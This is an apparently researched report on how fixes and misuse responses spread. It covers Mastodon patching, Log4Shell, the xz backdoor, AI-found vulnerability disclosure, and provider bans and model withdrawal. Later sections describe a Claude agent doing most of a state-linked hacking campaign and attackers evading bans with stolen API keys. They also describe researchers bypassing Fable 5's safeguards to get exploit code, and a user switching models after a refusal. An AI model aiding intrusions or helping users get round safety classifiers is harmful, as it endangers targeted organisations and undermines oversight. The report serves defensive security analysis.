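Older figures suggest that some servers take more than two months to install security fixes. Stanclift analysed FediDB's data in autumn 2023 and found that 16.2 per cent of servers were probably still exposed to serious flaws that Mastodon had fixed on 6 July. A third were exposed to flaws it had fixed on 19 September. But 92 of the 100 busiest servers had every fix, so the share of users at risk was probably much smaller than the share of servers. The data also included some dead servers and did not record patches that administrators had applied by hand.

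Administrators who fixed the impersonation flaw on their own servers still depended on others to do the same. The forged posts appeared on vulnerable servers, so attackers could deceive readers there by impersonating someone whose own server had the fix or didn't run Mastodon at all. Using a variety of software does limit the damage from some flaws. *Trust and Friction* (2025) quotes an administrator whose server escaped a Mastodon bug because it ran a different program.

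Mastodon issued many more security fixes in 2026. One corrected weak checks on email addresses, which matter to servers that restrict sign-ups by email domain, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41259* (2026). Anthropic (2026) discloses two other high-severity flaws, both found by its AI model Claude. Releasebot's *Mastodon Release Notes* (2026) lists security releases on 29 October and 3 November, five days apart. In 2024, a third of servers had not installed an urgent fix after five days.

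Mastodon published these releases without adoption figures, so they don't show whether administrators now update faster. Mastodon's *Trunk & Tidbits, July 2026* (2026) describes a new warning for administrators whose version no longer receives fixes, but the warning will do little for servers that nobody monitors.

### What became of IFTAS's services

Most of what IFTAS used in the 48-hour response of October 2024 was gone just over a year later. IFTAS raised just under $10,000 in 2024, and its director had never drawn a salary, according to its *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* (2025). In March 2025 it discontinued FediCheck, the tool that had applied the last blocks, and a service that scanned posts for child sexual abuse material (IFTAS, 2025). IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025) records that the scanning service had covered servers with about 450,000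 accounts. IFTAS Connect, the forum that had organised the response, closed on 30 October 2025. IFTAS blamed low participation as well as a lack of money, and offered group chats on the messaging app Signal instead.

In July 2026 IFTAS (2026) announced that it was replacing its last web service, which had already broken, and keeping its lists available as files that administrators can download or subscribe to. These include the Do Not Interact list and lists compiled from other servers' blocking decisions, with agreement thresholds of 51, 66 and 80 per cent.

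Fediverse software is starting to deliver such lists itself. GoToSocial, a program for small servers, can already import them automatically, and the video program PeerTube added list subscriptions in summer 2026, according to Hof (2026) in *Fediverse News*. Mastodon is building the same feature under a €614,000 contract with Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* (2026) explains that administrators will be able to apply a list automatically or review each suggestion. The feature will also support FIRES, engineer Emelia Smith's protocol for sharing moderation decisions, according to Connected Places. It was still experimental in the November beta of Mastodon 5.0, whose full release Mastodon (2026) announced on 2 December. The contract also covers shared spam-detection tools, due by mid-2027.

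### What blocking costs

Blocking a whole server can cut off many people who have done nothing wrong. *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (2021) examined servers running Pleroma, another fediverse program, and found that only 4.2 per cent of users on blocked servers had shared harmful posts, though it notes that some of the others might be unwelcome for other reasons. The blocking server's own users also lose part of their audience, as *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024) notes. The loss is smaller when the blocked server is nearly deserted, but Smith observed that February's blocks cut off real users too.

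Some administrators consider wrongful blocks less risky than missed ones. One administrator interviewed for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) argued that people can complain about a mistaken block and have it lifted, whereas failing to block a server could expose people to harassment. Several others wanted to check imported lists by hand. Automatic subscriptions would spread a block to many servers within hours, but they skip that check.

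Automatic subscriptions would also give the few people who keep lists more influence. If a list counts other servers' blocks, including those that subscribers copied automatically, an early mistake could appear to have more support than it does. Requiring more blocks before listing a server makes this less likely but lets more bad servers through. List-keepers can also stop maintaining their lists, as IFTAS's history shows, and a server that relies on an abandoned list has no protection against new attackers.

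Much of this work is unpaid. In February 2024, Sunny Garden received 69 Canadian dollars in donations and had expenses of 105. Surplus from earlier months covered the difference, and the administrator was prepared to pay any later shortfall personally. The workload has not eased since. In October 2026, a flaw in PHP, a programming language that some fediverse software uses, created urgent work for volunteers, and at least one server shut down temporarily, according to Hof (2026) in *Fediverse Report*.

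### What carries over to AI

Responders to AI misuse could use the approach used in October wherever a small number of neglected machines cause most of the harm, as may happen with abandoned installations of AI agents. They would need a way to find the machines, a message the owners can understand, and hosting companies willing to act when an owner doesn't answer. Mastodon's rule about inactive moderators could also be adapted, since software can withdraw a risky permission when nobody has attended to the installation for a week.

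Blocking by server already has limits on the fediverse. In October 2026, attackers took over many genuine accounts on a server called TechHub and sent spam from them. Hof notes that TechHub's administrators couldn't just ban the accounts in bulk, because they belonged to real users. AI could make such spam harder to filter by wording every message differently.

The bigger difference is that fediverse spam has to come from a named server, which the administrators of any other server can block. A privately run model has no such connection to block, and its user can send scam messages by email, by text or from new accounts on any social network. The spam script resembles an open-weight model more closely than the servers do. In February 2024 administrators closed or blocked the servers it was using, and the police may have detained its author, but eight months later somebody appears to have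 run it again.

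## Open-source vulnerability handling from Log4Shell to AI-found flaws

Every Mastodon server publishes its version number, so anyone can count how many have installed a fix. Most other open-source software is built into larger products, and its developers don't know who has copies. To repair a flaw, the upstream project corrects its code, and then everyone downstream has to install the corrected version. Downstream installation took a few days after an emergency in 2024, but it is still unfinished for Log4Shell, which was disclosed in 2021.

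### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that records events in Java programs, such as failed logins. A few volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it. In 2013 they added a feature that looked up certain addresses when they appeared in the text Log4j was recording. An attacker could type a specially written address into a login box, and Log4j would fetch a program from that address and run it. No one reported the danger to Apache until 2021.

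Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the Log4Shell flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. By 30 November a proposed fix was visible on GitHub, where Apache's developers share their code. The internet company Cloudflare later found signs of an attack dating from 1 December, though nobody has established whether the attacker had seen the proposed fix. A working exploit circulated on Twitter on 9 December, and mass attacks followed. Apache released Log4j 2.15.0 on 10 December, 16 days after Chen's report. That fix was incomplete, and Apache had to issue three more versions before the end of the month.

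The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, examined Log4Shell in its first review, published in July 2022. It found that many organizations struggled to find where they were using Log4j, because it was often embedded in other components. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board saw less exploitation than many experts had feared and knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure, but it noted that nobody was collecting authoritative data on exploitation. It called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

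Later figures support that forecast. The security firm Veracode scanned 38,278 applications in autumn 2023 and found that 2.8 per cent still contained a version open to Log4Shell. Sonatype, which runs the main library of Java components, reported that about 13 per cent of Log4j downloads in 2025 were of vulnerable versions. The first figure counts applications and the second counts downloads, so they are not directly comparable. Veracode's customers pay to have their software checked, so they are probably more careful than average, while automated systems may download the same old version thousands of times. The flaw can also return. Another security firm, Tenable, found in 2022 that 29 per cent of vulnerable machines had it again after their owners had fully removed it, for example because someone had installed an old product.

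### The xz backdoor

The second emergency was caused by sabotage. Nearly every Linux system includes xz Utils, a set of file compression tools that Lasse Collin had maintained for years, largely alone and unpaid. From late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, on 24 February 2024, released a version with a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor let whoever held a secret key run commands through OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in remotely.

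Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was measuring its performance on a test version of Debian Linux when he noticed that remote logins took half a second longer than they should. He also remembered odd error messages involving xz from a few weeks earlier. He traced the delay to the backdoor and told Debian's security team on 28 March. Debian restored an older version of xz the same day. Freund published his findings on 29 March, and the other affected distributions (packaged versions of Linux) rolled back within days.

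The rollback was quick because few systems had the backdoor. It had reached mainly test versions of Linux and distributions that update continuously. Their users install new software often, which is how they got the backdoor and how they soon replaced it. Jia Tan's version had circulated for 33 days, whereas Log4j's flaw had circulated for eight years, long enough for companies to build it into products that nobody was updating.

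People still argue over what the xz backdoor shows about open source. In 1999 the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Supporters of this view point out that Freund had no connection with xz and needed nobody's permission to inspect it. With a closed product, he could have done little more than report the slow logins to the manufacturer.

Critics reply that nobody had spotted the backdoor by reading the code. Jia Tan hid it in files that looked like test data and put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged release, which reviewers of the public code would not normally check. Freund said that finding it took many coincidences. Open code let him investigate quickly once he was suspicious, but it had not raised anyone's suspicions during the previous month.

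### Project Glasswing and its disclosure dashboard

AI models can search code for flaws even when no symptom, such as a slow login, points to a problem. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it had not released the model publicly because no AI company had strong enough safeguards against misuse. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

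Each finding from these scans begins as a candidate, which may be a crash or just a suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges its severity and, if the flaw is real, writes a report. The project's maintainers receive the report privately, under the usual coordinated disclosure terms with a 90-day limit. Anthropic counts the report as acknowledged when the maintainers respond and the flaw as patched upstream when they release a fix. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at their request.

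By 2 November 2026 there were 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent to be real. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly, so about three quarters of the candidates had gone through neither route.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
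| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Reported without the outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | not available | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched upstream | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in five months, but the number without a patch tripled. The number of reported flaws grew by an average of about 21 a day, and the number of patches by about 3.

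Many reports were recent, which lowers the share patched. In May Anthropic expected many more patches as the 90-day limits approached. Even if all 629 patches in the November figures had been for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports, or 61 per cent, would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true number could be lower because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November totals leave out many findings that proved to be duplicates, and some of these may have been among the early reports.

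Anthropic probably misses some patches too, because maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it and the company then has to find the fix by scanning the code. Some of the direct reports will never lead to a patch because they are false alarms. Maintainers also seem to deal with serious flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical (14 per cent), but only about 2 per cent of the rest. So 12 per cent is a poor estimate of how much of the danger they have removed.

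The outside firms' 94 per cent also needs careful interpretation, because a real bug is not always a security problem. On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities to curl, an internet data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, its lead developer, Stenberg, reports that 41 described real problems, a share close to the firms' figure. But his team accepted only five as vulnerabilities and classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Anthropic had rated all but one of the 45 as low severity, and curl had recently raised its own threshold, so the result may not apply to more serious findings.

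### Companies that fix their own code

Companies have patched their own software much faster. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with a total of 97 known patches for the open-source programme at the time.

Anthropic attributes most of the difference to who does the work. A company's engineers can find a flaw, fix it and deploy the new version without contacting anyone outside the company, while a volunteer maintainer has to understand a stranger's report, agree on a fix and coordinate its release.

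The figures also cover different populations. The companies had chosen to buy a scanning tool and had staff to act on its results, whereas many of the open-source projects received reports they had not asked for. Anthropic, which sells the tool and supplied the figure for the companies, did not say how many flaws the tool had found in the companies' code, so nobody can calculate the share they fixed. It also did not compare the severity of the two sets of flaws.

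Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests that open code does not by itself slow repair. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla has centralized control over the official version, employs engineers to maintain it, and can send updates automatically to most users.

### What maintainers can absorb

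After Log4Shell, GitHub introduced private vulnerability reporting, partly to prevent flaws on that scale from needing emergency fixes, according to ITPro's *GitHub launches private vulnerability reporting to secure the software supply chain*. Reports rose from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*.

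Individual projects saw similar jumps. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, had received about 20 reports in ten years and then more than 40 in a month. He wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that around three quarters contained something that needed attention.

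The Linux kernel's security list was receiving between five and ten reports a day by early 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Willy Tarreau, one of its maintainers, gave these figures in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team brought in more people to handle them. Almost every day, the list also received duplicate reports, in which different researchers had found the same bug. Tarreau had never seen this happen before.

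*curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that the curl team stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026, after a flood of worthless ones. By spring, reports of invented flaws had almost disappeared and accurate reports were arriving in large numbers. These took longer to handle because the team could no longer dismiss them at a glance. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) estimated that each report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw.

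Stenberg's curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected, and they knew of no emergency during that time. Stenberg called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while, though he could not rule out that attackers had gained from it. A report of one of curl's worst flaws in years arrived on 15 September. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October.

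Other projects took longer to reply. On 24 August the security company Wiz reported flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites. Wiz had already confirmed that an attacker could use them to run code on WordPress and Drupal sites without logging in. PHP's security team acknowledged the report four weeks later and released a fix on 21 October, 58 days after receiving it, according to a timeline in Willison (2026).

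*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. In projects with more than 50 contributors, respondents estimated that nearly a third of proposed code changes were of low quality or written by AI, and burnout was the main worry. The question grouped bad changes with AI-written ones, although some AI-written changes are good. It also didn't cover vulnerability reports, but the people who review code changes often have to review those too.

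Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so a small team can easily receive several while still working on the first. Slower reporting gives the team time to write a proper fix, and it does users little harm if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. However, the daily duplicate reports on the Linux list suggest that someone else often will find it.

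### Why public fixes undermine embargoes

Open-source developers usually write and review fixes in public, so each change, or commit, appears in the project's online code before most users can install it. Linux developers have long fixed security flaws quickly, without mentioning security, and trusted that outsiders would not pick out the important commits among thousands of others. jefftk, in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, argues that this works less well now because an AI model can cheaply assess every commit as it appears, and because there are so many security fixes that searching for them is more worthwhile.

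In May 2026 Hyunwoo Kim reported a flaw known as Dirty Frag to the Linux security team. Outsiders noticed the commit that fixed it and recognised its purpose. Kim decided that the embargo had been broken and published the technical details with a working exploit, according to *vulnerability embargos are dead* (Jericho, 2026).

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, described an even shorter interval of about ten minutes between a proposed patch becoming public and his website receiving probes for the kind of flaw it fixed. Websites receive many kinds of automated probes, so the timing could have been a coincidence. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) also quotes him as saying that his own AI agents, given only a rough idea of a flaw, found a way to exploit it well before the official patch was available. Willison notes that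 Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro for this task after Anthropic's Claude Fable refused it.

Developers disagree about what to do instead. Linux creator Linus Torvalds said that the kernel's private list had become almost unmanageable and that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret." According to the kernel's documentation, people who find a bug with AI should now treat it as public and send it directly to the maintainers of the affected code (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*). Tarreau (2026) argues that an embargo leaves users exposed to anyone who happens to find the same flaw. He removes unneeded details from his commit messages and releases the fix quickly.

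Vague commit messages also cause trouble for honest readers. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Debian developer Perez (2026) objected that they hide which commits matter for security. Debian supports older versions of many programs, so its volunteers have to find the important fixes and copy them into those versions. Attackers with AI tools may be better able than those volunteers to work out what a vague message conceals. Stanley (2026), who handles vulnerabilities for the cloud software OpenStack, doubted that every AI-found flaw is effectively public. He argued that searching with AI still takes time and money, and that somebody with enough of both could find any flaw. He still planned to remind colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

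curl's compromise depends on severity. Since 26 October it has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public and kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to use the lesser flaws. In return, outsiders can help to assess reports and check fixes before a release. This seems a sensible trade, as over 90 per cent of reports to curl in recent years were below high severity, and embargoes on minor flaws used up time that the team needed for the serious ones. It would be riskier for a project that often underestimates its flaws.

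### Reports that arrive with fixes

If maintainers are short of time, whoever finds a flaw can take on more of the work. GitHub and its owner Microsoft tested this in a pilot called Codename MDASH, which reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). GitHub staff removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each flaw by hand and proposed a fix. The manual checks took about two days per project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of those fixes, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*).

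Comparing the pilot's fix rate of 56 per cent with Anthropic's 12 per cent overstates the pilot's success. All six of its projects came from a list that GitHub already funds, and they had agreed to take part. The pilot also counts fixes that users cannot yet obtain, whereas Anthropic counts released fixes. By Anthropic's standard, the pilot's rate is 14 per cent, though many releases could still follow because its reports may have been very recent. A fairer test would randomly assign similar projects to receive either reports alone or reports with fixes, then compare how long fixes took to reach users.

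Maintainers' accounts suggest that the help was useful but would suit some projects better than others. A Netty maintainer said that fixing flaws had become the hard part, so a good patch saves that project a lot of time. An ImageMagick maintainer used to need 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand each report. At curl, assessing reports is the slow part, and a patch doesn't settle whether a bug is a vulnerability. Many of the 45 findings curl received in November came with proposed patches. Some of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix.

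Several large organizations have started to pay for this work. Infosecurity Magazine describes Akrites, a Linux Foundation project whose members each contribute one to ten engineers. The engineers remove duplicate reports, test proposed fixes and bring them to the upstream maintainers. Anyone who wants Akrites' help with a flaw must submit a patch. Akrites received thousands of reports in its first two months, about 30 per cent of them duplicates. Athena, from Chainguard, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, concentrate on their own members and customers. Athena patches flaws privately and gives members the corrected versions before disclosing the flaws upstream.

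Akrites' approach does more for other users because everyone can use a fix accepted upstream. Athena can protect its members sooner, but everyone else stays exposed until upstream disclosure. The private versions could also leak and reveal the flaws to attackers. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, told the magazine that starting such a project is much easier than coordinating disclosure at scale, and that public evidence of disclosures would be the real proof. Chainguard's claim to have processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July does not show how many upstream projects have released fixes.

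TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic is also putting $35 million of credits into open-source security. Grants will support patching in widely used projects, automation that other projects can copy, and designs that prevent whole types of attack. The credits could pay for a lot of AI-written code, but maintainers still have to decide whether to accept it, so the review backlog may grow unless projects also get more reviewers.

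### Copies that upstream cannot reach

None of these remedies installs a fix on a user's machine. In 2026 a large US power company found an old file called libcurl.dll on a Windows computer and asked Stenberg's team to update it. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team couldn't, because thousands of Windows applications include their own copy of curl's code and only whoever built a copy can safely replace it. A newer version might crash the application. Stenberg advised the company to find out which application used the file, much as organizations had to search for Log4j in 2021.

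Faster repair upstream gives companies more fixes to assess and install. The CVE programme, which gives each publicly known flaw a reference number, had published 88,601 flaws by 29 October 2026, up 125 per cent on the same date a year earlier, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. The reference numbers help companies work out which flaws affect them, but they now take longer to arrive. Craig-Wood used to get one from GitHub within three days. By August 2026 he was waiting three to four weeks and releasing fixes without them.

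Some copies will never have a fix to install. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of Akrites, told Infosecurity Magazine that between 16 and 40 per cent of open-source projects have been abandoned or retired but are still in use. He is looking for people to take them over.

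## Account bans and model withdrawal by hosted providers

Unlike the maintainers of open-source software, a company that hosts its own AI model can fix it for every user at once and search past conversations for signs of misuse. But the company can act only within its own service, and attackers who leave keep their tools and the data they stole.

### From a flagged request to a ban

A provider usually starts with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask for and what the main model produces. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's cybersecurity classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for flaws. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer attackers through but frustrates more programmers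 who mean no harm.

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals send 100 of the 10 million requests a provider receives in a day. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest will flag 99 criminal requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 100 is correct. A provider might refuse a request on those odds, but it needs better evidence before it bans a customer or calls the police.

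Provider staff read the conversations around a flagged request and look for other accounts with the same payment details, internet addresses or habits of phrasing. They can look back only as far as the company keeps data. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with its model Claude Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that this policy "carries real costs" with customers.

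Once staff have confirmed misuse, the provider can ban the linked accounts, warn the victims, inform the authorities and adjust its classifiers to detect the same pattern of misuse by other users. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model. A provider may still be slow to act, as xAI was in restricting the sexualized images its chatbot Grok produced.

Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers. The analysis covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't show what share of misuse the company detects.

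### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a few successful intrusions. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

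Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so the time to detection is unknown. It said only that the group escaped notice long enough to launch the campaign and that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Even a short delay could have been harmful. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to enter a database, copy it and sort the contents by their value to intelligence officers, while the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on the task.

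During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them instead of all at once. Early bans stop some attacks sooner, but they also warn the group while investigators are still looking for its other accounts. Anthropic didn't say how many accounts there were or when it closed the last one. If an account stayed open for all ten days, the group would have had time to use it for 40 six-hour database thefts.

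During those ten days Anthropic also notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its report in November, about two months after detecting the campaign. Anthropic had shared information privately with industry partners, but other defenders had to wait for the report.

The bans cut off the group's access to Claude but not to its victims' networks. The group had collected passwords and created a hidden account for later use, and it appears to have handed its access to other teams. Only the victims could change the passwords and close the hidden account, so notifying them mattered at least as much as the bans. Anthropic did not report how many of the 30 organizations it warned or how quickly they acted.

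The group's hacking tools were mostly free, open-source programs, and it had written its own software to coordinate them. It kept all of this after the bans and could have connected a different model. Anthropic had no direct way of knowing whether the group did so, because it could see only what the group did with Claude.

### What attackers do after a ban

Some attackers don't need their own accounts because they steal API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, and run the model at the customer's expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several such cases among the operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to leak it, used one stolen key for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political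 parties and media for a month accessed Claude only through stolen keys.

Stolen keys make both detection and bans less effective. The attacker's requests are mixed with those of a legitimate business, and an investigator who follows the payment details will find the victim. If the provider disables the key, the customer's service stops working until the customer installs a new one, and the thief may already have another. One Russian-speaking criminal switched automatically to a victim's keys after stealing them, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

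Attackers can complete a breach in far less than three weeks. In one ShinyHunters breach, they went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. To prevent such a breach, a provider would have to notice and act within those three hours, rather than the ten days its investigators had in 2025.

Anthropic appears to expect some banned users to return. After it banned a Chinese-speaking group that had targeted about fifty organizations, it added monitoring to catch related activity. There is less evidence on whether banned users switch to other models. The French-speaking hacktivist's software already checked findings from different AI models, so a ban by one provider would have left other providers' models available.

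OpenAI described a clearer example in its February 2026 report on malicious use. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI had not yet banned the user, but banned users have the same alternatives, including open-weight models. How often banned groups switch to these models is unknown, because the provider that banned them can no longer see what they do.

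### How far outsiders can check providers' reports

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own work. After the September report, a user on X complained that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified" (The National, 2026). The complaint is largely justified for the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic named none of the victims and published no indicators, such as internet addresses or malware names, that other defenders could look for in their own records.

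The reports are also selective. Anthropic wrote in September that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel ones, so they can't show how common misuse is. The reports also leave out every attacker the company failed to notice, which makes its detection look better than it is.

Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's September report because it includes indicators for several groups. Two months earlier, in July 2026, Microsoft had described the method used in one of the report's cases, a Russian espionage operation in which attackers tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to steal guests' data and infect their devices. Microsoft's account is good independent evidence that the attacks happened, but it doesn't confirm Claude's role in them. Google has separately reported an AI-built exploit for a previously unknown flaw, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds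 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

Press coverage adds little confirmation. CyberScoop, for example, attributed to Anthropic the statement that it had disrupted each operation. Some of the company's admissions are easier to believe because a company trying only to impress its customers would probably not make them. One is that someone had run attacks on its model for a month with stolen keys. But only someone with access to Anthropic's logs could check how much of the work Claude did, or find out which cases the company left out.

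### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is much better documented by outside sources, including government letters, other companies' service notices and testimony to Congress. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work.

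Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on both models. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide them to "any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to a Bloomberg passage republished by News Times (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. The timeline below draws on Anthropic's statements and on copies of service notices in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

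| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the order | 0 |
| 13 June, 00:50 | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3.5 hours |
| 13 June, 01:26 | Amazon's cloud service announces that it is revoking access in all regions | 4 hours |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets approved organizations use Mythos 5 again | 14 days |
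| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models | 18 days |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores general access to Fable 5 | 19 days |

The notices give the time the companies announced the suspension, which may differ slightly from when the last user lost access. The suspension was still far faster than the fediverse's best-documented emergency update, which took 19 hours to reach almost half of active Mastodon servers.

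An order like this would have achieved much less against an open-weight model. If Fable 5 had been open-weight and downloaded at the same rate as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about 300,000 copies would have been outside Anthropic's control when the order came three days after release.

### Who lost service and how it returned

The suspension affected Anthropic's website, API, and Claude Code and Cowork agents, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people." Anthropic's older models still worked, so many customers had a substitute. The note-taking and planning software company Notion moved customers' automated agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) lists the outage as minor, although it lasted almost 19 days.

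Security teams that had used Mythos 5 had no equivalent. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Within three days, about 100 security leaders demanded that the government reverse the order. They argued that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu filled the gap with its model GLM-5.2, according to Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

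Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that had alarmed the government. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

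### Whether the flaw justified the shutdown

The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work and said it had seen no evidence of a harmful result. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models asked to demonstrate the exploit could do so.

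If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers, who could still use the other models. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted to make its product available again. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found its safeguards extremely strong before and after the change. That judgement is about the safeguards in general, so it doesn't show how dangerous Amazon's finding was.

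Officials gave a different account. The administration told Axios that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. In July the head of US export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Asked for more about the evaluation, he pointed to the same Commerce Department centre. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

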